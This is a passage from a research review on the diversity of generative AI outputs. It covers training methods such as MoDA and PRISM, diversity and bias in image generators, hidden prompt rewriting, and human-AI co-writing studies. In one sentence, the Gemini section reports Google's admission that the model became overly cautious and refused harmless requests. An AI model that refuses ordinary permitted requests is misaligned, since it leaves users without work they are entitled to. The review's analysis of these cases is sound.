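Other researchers score each group of answers as a whole. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) base the reward on the kind of determinant that PoolDPP uses to select varied sets. *Forty Shades of Blue* objects that this gives every answer in a group the same diversity reward, regardless of how much each one contributed to the variety.

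### Training the model to vary on request

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents a method called MoDA, which trains a model to vary its answers according to a role given in the prompt, because a model that always gives unusual answers would be annoying when someone wants the standard one. During training, six copies of each prompt begin with "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The numbers have no meaning at first, but the reward encourages the model to answer differently under each one. Users can later request several roles to get a range of answers, or leave the role out to get an ordinary answer.

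Each answer earns a quality score plus its distance from the nearest of the other five answers. Using the nearest answer prevents one strange response from making five identical ones look varied. An answer gets the distance bonus only if it passes a quality threshold, and there are penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and mentioning the role. To set the threshold, the researchers scored five answers from the original model and calculated

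threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If those scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. This threshold rules out gibberish but is well below the original model's average of 5, so mediocre answers can still get the bonus.

The table shows the mean pairwise distance and quality for Qwen3-8B before and after training, with the model's written reasoning off and on. The chat requests had no quality score for the answers themselves.

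| Test | Reasoning | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat requests | Off | 0.132 | 0.482 | no data | no data |
| NoveltyBench | Off | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses | Off | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for research papers | Off | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| Open-ended chat requests | On | 0.136 | 0.909 | no data | no data |
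| NoveltyBench | On | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | On | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Ideas for research papers | On | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

With reasoning off, the results are good for NoveltyBench and mixed elsewhere. With reasoning on, the distances are suspiciously large. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, even answers to completely different requests were typically only 0.8 to 0.9 apart. The two studies may have used different embedding models, but a distance of 0.909 between answers to the same request suggests that many of them had stopped addressing it. The fall in NoveltyBench quality from 4.90 to 3.39 also suggests this.

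The paper reports that accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it on. However, accuracy on school maths fell from 90.3% to 83.9% with reasoning on. Because these tests used no role numbers, they show that ordinary use did not suffer overall, but they do not measure the quality of the varied answers.

Retraining increased variety much more than prompting did here. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the retrained model named 40 different shades, more than twice as many as the original model did with either a plain prompt or the random string. On open-ended chat requests with reasoning on, the random string raised the distance only from 0.136 to 0.178. Adding the role numbers without training also helped less than retraining, and MoDA's distance was 77% higher.

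The researchers also retrained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and Diverse Preference Optimization. On NoveltyBench, Diverse Preference Optimization scored higher than DARLING's original recipe on both variety (0.380 against 0.335) and quality (4.87 against 4.00), the reverse of what Li and colleagues had found. All the models received role numbers in these tests, though only MoDA's had been trained with them. The rankings evidently depend on the model and the set-up, and researchers who invent a method are rarely the best people to test competing ones.

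One kind of repetition can replace another. When asked for a well-received book that appears in top book lists, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. However, four of these titles contain "night", and some are odd choices for such a list.

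As with personas, this makes different users' answers less alike only if a service gives them different roles.

### Noise and annotations

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses random noise instead of role numbers. Several models answered each training prompt, and the answers were grouped by meaning. Software then built a varied set by repeatedly adding whichever answer covered the most new groups. During training, PRISM added random numbers to the embeddings of special tokens, such as the markers in the chat format. The model saw different good answers to the same prompt under different noise, so it could learn to use the noise to choose between them. When the model is later used, new noise leads to different answers.

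They also compared PRISM with verbalized sampling on writing stories and continuing book openings. Each table cell gives a variety score, then a quality score, both out of 100.

| Model and task | Original model | Ordinary training on examples | Verbalized sampling | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, stories | 30.2, 36.1 | 30.9, 43.7 | 42.1, 42.3 | 41.4, 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 18.5, 32.2 | 19.9, 38.9 | 31.9, 33.4 | 32.1, 41.3 |
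| Llama 3.1 8B, stories | 29.9, 36.0 | 29.6, 41.7 | 40.7, 40.4 | 39.6, 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, books | 16.7, 28.1 | 17.4, 37.2 | 31.6, 35.0 | 29.8, 40.7 |

Verbalized sampling gave about as much variety as PRISM, without any retraining. PRISM did better on quality, but part of that gain was unrelated to variety. Its 10,000 training prompts came from the same two collections as the tests, and ordinary training on such prompts also improved quality. A fairer test would use verbalized sampling on the model that had received the ordinary training.

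Most of PRISM's extra variety came from the choice of examples. For Qwen's stories, training on the varied examples without noise gave a variety score of 40.1, compared with 30.9 for randomly chosen examples and 41.4 for full PRISM. The noise mainly raised quality, from 41.8 to 51.0. This supports the advice from Karouzos and colleagues to broaden the example answers, and a developer could follow it without adding noise.

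Springer and colleagues separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If z is a short description of the content, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where R is the chance of choosing each description, Q is the chance of writing the answer given that description, and the sum runs over all possible descriptions. Ordinary post-training changes both. A developer may want to improve Q, so that the model follows instructions, but keep the base model's wide range of content in R.

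One method adds written annotations to documents during the original training. A passage from an old novel, for example, has labels for its topic (family relationships), domain (literature), action (departure) and the people in it. The examples in post-training also have annotations, but this stage trains the model only on the answers. When someone uses the model, it first writes an annotation and then an answer to match. The approach resembles Gacha Decoding, except that the model draws its plan, the annotation, from a distribution it learned in training.

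On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary post-training and the base model. Variety was also higher than with ordinary training on three other sets of requests, and it increased with model size. Asking ordinary post-trained models for several answers in one reply raised variety but did not close the gap. The main drawback of annotations is that they have to be in the data from the start, so adding the method to a finished model is expensive. Ignoring errors in the annotations also doesn't completely protect R, because the same weights produce the annotations and the answers.

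*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a post-trained model to insert a marker where it should switch to writing more like a base model. People rated the retrained model's stories as more creative than the original's in 70.3% of cases, and its output was at least as varied as that of methods that run several models together.

### Matching a population's answers

A model that simulates survey respondents should give answers as varied as people's, and no more so. Skobelev and colleagues found that models can be either too uniform or too varied, and they show how training can lead to either error. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and a model exactly copies the shares in its training data. With only four examples, an uneven split is likely, and on average the model's answers will match each other 1.25 times as often as people's do. With 100 examples,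 the ratio falls to 1.01. Now suppose 90% of people give the same answer and the model starts out choosing evenly. Until it learns the real split, its answers match each other only 0.61 times as often as people's do.

They also prove a limit on the error. If C is the chance that two answers match, then

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL

where KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the target's and is 0 when they are identical. The limit is loose. If people choose evenly among ten answers and KL is only 0.01, the model could still offer as few as five effective choices.

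Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on answers to three large surveys, using a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. With enough data, the typical ratio moved close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, it moved toward 1 from above and below, though this counts only programs that software could parse. These results seem to contradict Springer and colleagues' finding that more examples reduce variety. The results probably differ because Skobelev and colleagues' examples came from the population that the model was supposed to match.

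Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on the shares of people who gave each answer. For a question about spending more on education, for example, the target was 53.8% "a top priority", 34.0% "important", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". The loss for each question is

loss = −Σ (share of people) × log(model's probability)

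which is lowest when the two distributions match. On unseen questions from the same opinion surveys, the average distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before training. Using the best single temperature for all questions gave 0.17. Setting a separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing people's answers in advance.

Open-ended questions were much harder. For questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books, Jo measured the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match those of 100 people. Training on about 870 questions reduced this share only from about 74% to 67% on new questions. On 20% of the new questions, the model still gave no answer that any of the people had given, down from 30%.

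### Variety outside the trained tasks

The gains are more likely to carry over when the new task resembles the training task. Jo found that training on one survey topic helped with related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. But the model trained on *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively, perhaps because it had learned to give the short, popular answers that win the game. MoDA's gains carried over to scientific hypotheses, which were not in its training data, but hardly at all to ideas for research papers. These mixed results are a reason to test a retrained model on tasks that its training left out.

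Some kinds of sameness also survive training meant to preserve variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform. Embedding distances may miss these patterns, because two stories about different people in different places can both move from loss to hope. Human readers, or a judging model told to look for such patterns, would be more likely to notice them.

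The quality score needs the same care. A model rewarded only for distance will soon write nonsense, as in the closed conversations that Kong and colleagues tested. When the MoDA researchers removed the quality score and threshold, their model gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the role numbers. A threshold helps only if the reward model gives poor answers low scores.

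Meta researchers led Diverse Preference Optimization and DARLING, and Apple researchers contributed to PRISM and to training with annotations. They applied the methods to research versions of models, so their results don't show that either company, or any other major developer, trains its released models this way.

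## Image generators and hidden prompt changes

Pictures made from the same prompt can share a composition, a style or a kind of person. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 3 repeatedly produced nearly the same person in nearly the same scene when the prompt left those details open, even though different noise should give different pictures.

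Style can be just as uniform. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) examined 30,000 pictures that three models made of everyday activities, such as listening to music, in periods from the 17th century to the 21st. The prompts did not mention a style, but a classifier labelled 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's 17th-century pictures as engravings. Asking for photorealism and discouraging black and white reduced this only to 83%. For the 1950s, the same request changed the most common style from black-and-white photographs (66%) to illustrations (82%).

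### How guidance reduces variety

Guidance is a setting that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the model predicts what noise to remove, once with the prompt and once without it. The software then calculates

guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

where w is the guidance weight. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the software uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged. Above 1 it goes further in the same direction, which, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), improves the match with the prompt but reduces variety.

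Guidance roughly raises the fit between picture and prompt to the power w, the guidance weight. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common in general, and at a weight of 1 the model draws the first kind 60% of the time for the prompt "a doctor". That share would rise to about 81% at a weight of 3.5 and about 95% at 7.5. Preference training can make a language model favor its likelier outputs more strongly in much the same way.

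The simplest remedy is to lower the weight, though the images then match the prompt less closely. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the weight from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered both Stable Diffusion 1.4's Vendi score and its coverage of the range found in real photographs.

The weight can also change during generation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that strong guidance reduces overall variety in the early steps and variety in fine details in the late steps. In pictures of a futuristic city, for example, strong late guidance made the flying cars nearly identical. The paper recommends weak guidance at the start and end and strong guidance in the middle.

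### Pushing the pictures in a batch apart

Lee and colleagues' method, DetNO, changes the starting noise instead of the guidance. The model first makes a rough one-step estimate of each finished picture in a batch. These estimates already show the layout and main colours. DetNO combines the similarities between them into a determinant, the kind of score that PoolDPP uses to select varied texts. It then adjusts the noise to raise that score, with a penalty for moving any estimate far from its original. The model then generates the pictures as usual.

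The table compares DetNO with ordinary generation and with CNO, an earlier method that also adjusts the noise but compares pictures only in pairs. The tests used 2,000 photo captions as prompts, with three pictures per prompt for Stable Diffusion XL and five for the other models. The highest possible Vendi score equals the number of pictures. Lower self-similarity means more variety, and a higher CLIPScore means a closer match with the prompt.

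| Model | Method | Vendi score | Self-similarity | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Ordinary | 4.74 | 0.151 | 30.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CNO | 4.77 | 0.138 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DetNO | 4.80 | 0.123 | 31.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Ordinary | 2.86 | 0.203 | 31.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CNO | 2.87 | 0.187 | 31.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | DetNO | 2.89 | 0.172 | 31.7 |
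| Stable Diffusion 3 | Ordinary | 4.25 | 0.294 | 31.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CNO | 4.32 | 0.276 | 31.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DetNO | 4.40 | 0.254 | 31.9 |

DetNO lowered self-similarity by 14–19% and hardly changed how well the images matched the prompt. It raised Vendi scores only slightly, but ordinary generation was already close to the maximum, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 scoring 4.74 out of 5. Yet the paper's sample pictures from that model look nearly identical. Those samples may be extreme cases, but the score may also fail to reflect much of the sameness that a viewer would notice.

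Without the penalty, some pictures had corrupted colours or looked like cartoons. Even with it, a model that predicts human preferences rated DetNO's pictures slightly lower than ordinary ones from Stable Diffusion XL and 3. The determinant contributed little in batches of five. Replacing it with the sum of the similarities between pairs, with everything else unchanged, gave almost the same Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (4.801 against 4.802).

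Lee and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They trained classifiers on one real photograph and 16 generated pictures of each bird species or breed of cat or dog. With DetNO's pictures, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 26.3% for birds and from 52.2% to 54.2% for cats and dogs. Only the gain for birds was statistically significant.

Other methods change the model's internal representations instead of the noise. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that its method, DAVE, produced more varied batches of four pictures than four rival methods, with a marginal loss of quality.

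All of these methods need access to the generation process, so they mainly suit people who run open models. Increasing the variety within one batch doesn't make one user's batch differ from another's. The methods also don't control which features change, so a batch can vary in camera angle and clothing and still show the same kind of person every time.

### Who appears in the picture

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) compares GPT-4o's image generation with the older DALL-E 3 on prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person".

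| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People shown as male | 86% | 79% |
| People shown as white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |

For more than half of the prompts, GPT-4o showed the same gender in all 20 pictures. GPT-4o is not a diffusion model, so diffusion cannot be the only cause of such defaults.

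The overall shares of men and women can hide this kind of sameness. A generator that always drew chief executives as men and nurses as women could still draw equal numbers of each sex. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four of five models drew nurses and teachers mostly as women, and most of the five drew chief executives and software engineers mostly as men.

Newer models still have skewed defaults. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared US Census data with images generated from prompts that hint at race through a surname, a place or a job. Google's Imagen-4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their Census share was above 5%, including "A person from Baltimore".

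### Changes the user doesn't see

A service can counter these defaults by changing the request before the model receives it. If the user types "a doctor", the software might send "a South Asian woman who works as a doctor". This resembles adding random personas to text prompts, except that the service chooses the additions and the user may never learn of them.

*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes an automatic correction that OpenAI introduced in 2022 for prompts that described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. With this correction, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI also didn't say how the technique worked.

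OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that ChatGPT rewrote vague requests and added more diverse descriptions of people, because early users' pictures had mostly shown people who were white, young and female. The 2025 tests found mostly men, so the default evidently depends on the prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, add its own biases and go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things.

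OpenAI had better but slower ways to rewrite prompts than the one it launched. On its internal scale, which is meaningful only for comparing versions, the original instructions to ChatGPT scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second rewrite raised the score to 75.3 with GPT-4 and 77.1 with a specially trained GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

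Google's Gemini showed too much variety in some images, the opposite of a narrow default. In February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, Google suspended Gemini's images of people. Some had shown racially diverse Vikings and Wehrmacht soldiers, and female popes (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Overcorrection*). Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may want more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan added that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests, but did not say whether the tuning involved adding words to prompts.

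The mistake was to add variety without first deciding what should vary. Gender and race are open in a prompt for "a doctor" but not in one for "a pope of the Middle Ages."

### The cost in historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a service skips that decision. They collected 756 combinations of a historical event and a role, such as the leaders of a revolt. GPT-4o used Wikipedia passages to label the races or genders of the people involved, and two human checkers reviewed a sample of the labels and judged about 93% correct. The researchers then requested pictures of these people with and without added wording meant to increase diversity.

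A classifier identified the groups in each picture. Accuracy is the share of groups, out of seven racial groups or two genders, that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white and Black people, it is right about six of the seven racial groups. The table gives DALL-E 3's results for one of the two added wordings, which said that anyone could fill the role regardless of race or gender. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

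| Request | Accuracy, race | Accuracy, gender | Average surplus of racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 78.4% | 1.3 |
| With diversity wording | 56.4% | 69.7% | 2.2 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 71.8% | 1.6 |
| The same, with facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 78.1% | 1.8 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% | 1.0 |

The diversity wording lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points on both race and gender. Stable Diffusion 2 lost less accuracy, falling from 63.7% to 60.8% on race. The paper's overall averages should be read with some caution because the gender results for the other wording are identical for both models on all four measures, which is probably a copying error.

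In the most successful remedy, a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and added the relevant facts to the prompt. The resulting pictures were more accurate than those from plain requests. But Wan and colleagues used the same search procedure to label the correct answers, so the test favours this remedy. All the cases were historical, so the results don't show whether the remedy would keep the variety in pictures of "a doctor".

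Friedrich and colleagues tested nine image generators with 60 descriptions. Twenty leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 fix the gender, such as "pope", and 20 fix the race, such as "samurai". Most of the models showed too little variety for the open descriptions. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety, but it also changed attributes that the description had fixed.

They then tried several remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering pictures toward random genders and races also changed people whose gender or race should have stayed fixed. The most effective remedy had a language model decide which attributes the prompt left open, then write suitable ones into it. This increased variety without the inappropriate changes. The test was small, and an AI model classified the people in the pictures, but the result supports checking what a request leaves open before changing it.

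Prompt changes can also overcorrect on ordinary requests. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Grok-2 generated images with few or no white people for several occupations when the prompt asked for diversity. *FairImagen* (2025) found that a prompt-based method added women to historically male roles, such as blacksmith, while its own post-processing method did not.

Image generators can produce more varied pictures without becoming less accurate. GPT-4o's pictures were more varied than DALL-E 3's on open prompts. On prompts with a predictable answer, such as "The founding fathers", the people's attributes matched expectations 97% of the time for GPT-4o and 92% for DALL-E 3. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests with its own prompts. Whether the improvement has lasted is unclear, because neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026)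 reports either measure.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for hidden changes is that leaving a prompt alone is not neutral. If someone doesn't specify a gender or race, the model has to pick one, and without a correction it may pick the same one for nearly everybody. A person who requests only one picture can't see this pattern. An unchanged prompt also doesn't guarantee historical accuracy. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić added no demographic terms, yet one of the models they tested, FLUX.1, drew more men cooking in past centuries than seemed plausible. They used GPT-4o's estimates of the plausible shares, so the comparison can reveal only large errors.

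Someone still has to choose the target, such as equal shares for each group, the population of the user's country or the actual workforce. In the Census comparison, models came fairly close to the real shares for software developers, few of whom are Black or Hispanic. That is a success only if the pictures should show the profession as it is. OpenAI acknowledged that its choices for DALL-E 3 might not match any particular culture or region.

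The main argument against hidden prompt changes is that users can't object to a change they don't see. A teacher who requests a picture of a medieval market may take the people in it as historical evidence, unaware that software added their descriptions to the prompt. If a picture looks wrong, the user can't tell whether the model or the rewritten prompt caused the problem. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that people accept diversity in generated images more readily when it is transparent and fits the context.

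A service could meet much of this objection by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it or turn rewriting off. Alibaba's programming interface for its image models lets users turn it off, according to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image always run their language model first. OpenAI's and Google's users therefore can't compare a picture with one made from their own unaltered words, though this doesn't show that any of these services currently adds demographic terms.

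## Dividing the work between people and the model

People can use a model for different steps of creative work. A writer can ask it for ideas and then write the story alone, write a draft for the model to polish, or have the model write the story and then change a few words. The model may be equally repetitive in all three cases, but the writer has much more chance to depart from its suggestions in the first than in the last.

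### Eleven ways to share a task

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, compared these arrangements on the same eight tasks. (A different Nguyen led the work on min-p.) In four of the tasks, people proposed a creative scientific hypothesis, for example to explain why the stars are disappearing one by one. In the other four, they wrote a story of three to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The researchers collected about 50 works for each task in each of 11 settings, or about 4,400 in all.

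In one setting, people worked alone. The other ten tested five ways of dividing the work between people and AI, each with two kinds of AI. One kind was a single model, Qwen3-235B, and the other was a mixture, in which software picked one of five models and gave it a persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast who lives in Washington. The last two columns of the table show how much more variety the mixture produced than the single model when everyone used AI, as a percentage of the variety people produced working alone.

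| Arrangement | Ideas | Draft | Final text | Gain from mixture, hypotheses | Gain from mixture, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI's answer | AI | AI | AI | +43.8 | +46.2 |
| Edit the AI's draft | AI | AI | Person | +4.4 | +13.5 |
| Have the AI finish a person's draft | Person | Person | AI | +13.8 | +18.4 |
| Have the AI write from a person's ideas | Person | AI | AI | +13.2 | +18.4 |
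| Write from the AI's ideas | AI | Person | Person | −2.0 | +7.6 |

With the single model, variety fell most when people copied the model's answers. It also fell, but by less, when people edited the model's draft or the model finished theirs. Asked to explain what was happening to the stars, unaided people suggested that an artist was erasing them, that a cloud was blocking them, or that aliens were draining their energy. Three of the model's answers blamed dark matter: one described it as a sheet, another as a sheet of living organisms, and the third as a living wave.

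Sharing the work produced the most variety when the model supplied the ideas and people wrote the text. When everyone worked this way, hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text, variety was lower for both hypotheses and stories. So who writes the final text seems to matter more than who has the first idea, at least when the ideas are phrases of three to five words, as they were here.

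Copying also took the least time and produced the largest gain in quality, which people rated on usability and creativity. Having the model finish a person's draft gave better quality than having the person edit the model's draft, but saved almost no time. Copying is therefore the tempting choice, which creates the same social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described.

The mixture helped most where the AI had the most control. Personas alone accounted for 54% of its gain for copied hypotheses and 67% for copied stories, so a service with only one model could get much of the benefit by using personas. These percentages are rough, because only about ten of the 50 works in each mixed setting came from the model used for the comparison. Two rows of the published story results are also identical to three decimal places, which may be a transcription error.

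The variety score was an average distance between pairs of embeddings. Because this kind of measure has known weaknesses, Nguyen and colleagues also had three people sort 200 hypotheses from a separate experiment into groups that shared an idea. Sets of 20 answers contained an average of 7.5 groups when people worked alone, 1.8 when they copied a single model and 7.2 when they copied a mixture. When people wrote from AI ideas, the average was 7.7 with a single model and 8.5 with a mixture. The differences among the four higher scores are small for a test with two tasks, but copying a single model clearly reduced variety.

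### Variety when only some people use AI

In practice, some people use the tool and others don't. Let x be the adoption rate, the share of people who use it. Two works drawn at random can then both come from people working alone, both come from AI users, or come from one of each. Nguyen and colleagues weight the average difference in each case by how often it occurs:

collective diversity = (1 − x)² × D_alone + x² × D_AI + 2x(1 − x) × D_between

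D_alone is the average difference between two works made without AI, D_AI is the average difference between two works made with AI, and D_between is the average difference between a work made without AI and a work made with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D_alone is 0.60, D_AI is 0.40 and D_between is 0.58. At half adoption, collective diversity is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.54. Diversity falls by 0.06 from no adoption to half, and by another 0.14 from half to full. At 10% adoption it is still 0.594, so a company that tested the tool on a tenth of its staff would probably not notice the drop.

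Suppose a better-designed tool raises D_AI to 0.58 and D_between to 0.64. Half adoption then gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.615, which is higher than with no adoption (0.60) or full adoption (0.58). The score peaks at about 0.616, when adoption is 40%. Such a peak occurs whenever D_between is larger than both other values, because a mixed population then contains two different kinds of work. Several of the curves for the mixture of models had such a peak.

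A peak doesn't necessarily mean that the population has more ideas. If AI users write in a recognizable style, their works will be further from unaided works even when the plots are the same, which will raise D_between.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated the adoption rates in their main study by mixing works from people who had to use AI with works from people who had none, in different proportions. To check the simulation, they let 50 new people per setting decide whether to accept help from GPT-5.4 with the hypotheses. Half chose to copy the model's answers, 53% to edit its drafts and 67% to take its ideas. The variety of the hypotheses in these settings was 84%, 94% and 105% of the level for people working alone, close to the 83%, 91% and 104% predicted by mixing the collected works at the same rates.

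Mixing was less accurate at predicting quality. With AI ideas, for example, it predicted a 5% gain over people working alone, but quality was 5% lower when people could choose whether to use them. People who accept help may differ from those who decline it. Neither test covers what happens over time as people who never use AI start reading and imitating work by people who do.

The researchers also tried to predict the curve for a new tool before anyone had used it. They treated works made with AI as if a share λ came straight from the model and the rest from people working alone. Under this simplification, variety depends on λ multiplied by x, the share of people who use the tool. A tool that 80% of people use but that shapes only a quarter of each work therefore has about the same effect as one that 20% of people copy outright. On settings left out of the fitting, the predictions had an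 average error of 0.016, about half that of predictions based on the adoption rate alone. The tests used the same eight tasks, so the method may do worse on new ones.

### Letting the model polish but not invent

The metaphor experiment by Dong and Yakura also separates inventing from polishing. Its 644 participants each described four experiences, such as a very boring class or the messiest room they had lived in, by completing the sentences "It feels like ..." and "This is because ...". One group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. Another thought of a metaphor first and then received five suggested explanations for it. Native speakers' metaphors became more alike when they received AI ideas, but not detectably so when they received AI help with the explanation.

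About half of the participants were non-native English speakers, with 34 first languages between them. Without AI, their metaphors were more varied than those of native speakers, and their average similarity to the rest of the pool was 0.024 lower. This gap shrank to 0.006 with AI ideas, but only to 0.018 when AI helped just with the explanation. Dong and Yakura correctly conclude that AI ideas made the advantage undetectable, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

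The finding that polishing is harmless is also uncertain. For native speakers, the estimated increase in similarity was 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.027). The upper end is three-quarters of the increase that AI ideas caused (0.036). When the comparison included the explanations, help with the explanation raised similarity by 0.046 and AI ideas raised it by 0.028, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. So this division of labour protected the variety of the central ideas, but the text the model wrote became more uniform.

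Non-native speakers who used AI could work with it in their own language and have the answer translated at the end. The 37% who did so wrote the most varied metaphors of any AI users, with an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers. People chose the language themselves, so the difference may reflect who they were rather than the language they used. Still, a service could easily let people think in their own language and translate late.

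Raters who did not know how each metaphor was produced scored native speakers' metaphors higher when the writers received either AI ideas or help with the explanation. AI ideas raised the score for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points out of 100 and the score for aptness and explanation quality by 3.1. Help with the explanation raised these scores by 2.9 and 3.2. For non-native speakers, AI ideas improved only the aptness and explanation score, and help with the explanation did not significantly change either score. AI ideas also improved weak metaphors more than strong ones. Many writers would therefore prefer to receive ideas, unless someone rewards originality separately.

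### One role for a person in a chain of models

Companies increasingly have models carry out several steps in a row, with a person involved at only one of them. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues, who are not the team behind DARLING, tested which step that should be. Each story went through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, a different person carried out each stage. In others, a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did. In the rest, people took one role and the model did everything else. Each arrangement had about 24 chains, spread over four story prompts.

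Another 227 people rated creativity from 1 to 7. Variety is a story's average embedding distance from other stories on the same prompt. The mixed-chain figures are for the final version.

| People's role | Variety | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage | 0.53 | 4.35 |
| Plan | 0.36 | no data |
| Draft | 0.28 | no data |
| Review | 0.21 | 5.33 |
| Revision | 0.40 | 4.54 |
| None | 0.19 | 5.10 |

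Human review barely changed variety, because the model that revised the story could ignore the comments. A human plan closed about half the gap in variety between the all-AI and all-human chains. Human revision closed slightly more of it, and no model could rewrite the result afterwards. But the comparison favours revision, since the chains with human revision had two rounds of human work, compared with one in the chains with a human plan.

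Stories that people drafted from the model's plan began about as varied as stories the model drafted from a person's plan, but they lost much of that variety when AI revised them. Two rounds of revision lowered their variety score by 0.076, compared with 0.04 for the stories people had planned. A plot decided in the plan apparently survives rewriting better than what a writer adds in the draft.

An analysis of the edits suggests why. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the changes were paraphrases and another 10% added detail. People more often removed a story element or turned it into something else. In one human chain, a young man asleep on a bench became an AI waking up to its first experiences. Another model labelled the edits, so the exact shares are uncertain.

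Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it increased variety and kept creativity at the AI's level, whereas human revision reduced creativity. Their evidence on creativity is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the mixed arrangements did not differ significantly from each other. Only human revision differed significantly from either the all-human or the all-AI chains, and the study had so few chains that it could have missed a real loss of creativity. It also used an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, at a temperature of only 0.5. Raising the temperature or adding personas made the all-AI stories more varied, but still less varied than the human ones.

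Terwiesch and colleagues saw similar effects with product ideas. The AI's ideas were much more varied when people guided the exploration of the problem, although people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas. But variety fell sharply when the researchers had a model rewrite 100 ideas twice to make each one bolder. A request to polish a text should therefore say which parts to leave unchanged.

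### Why the results on AI ideas differ

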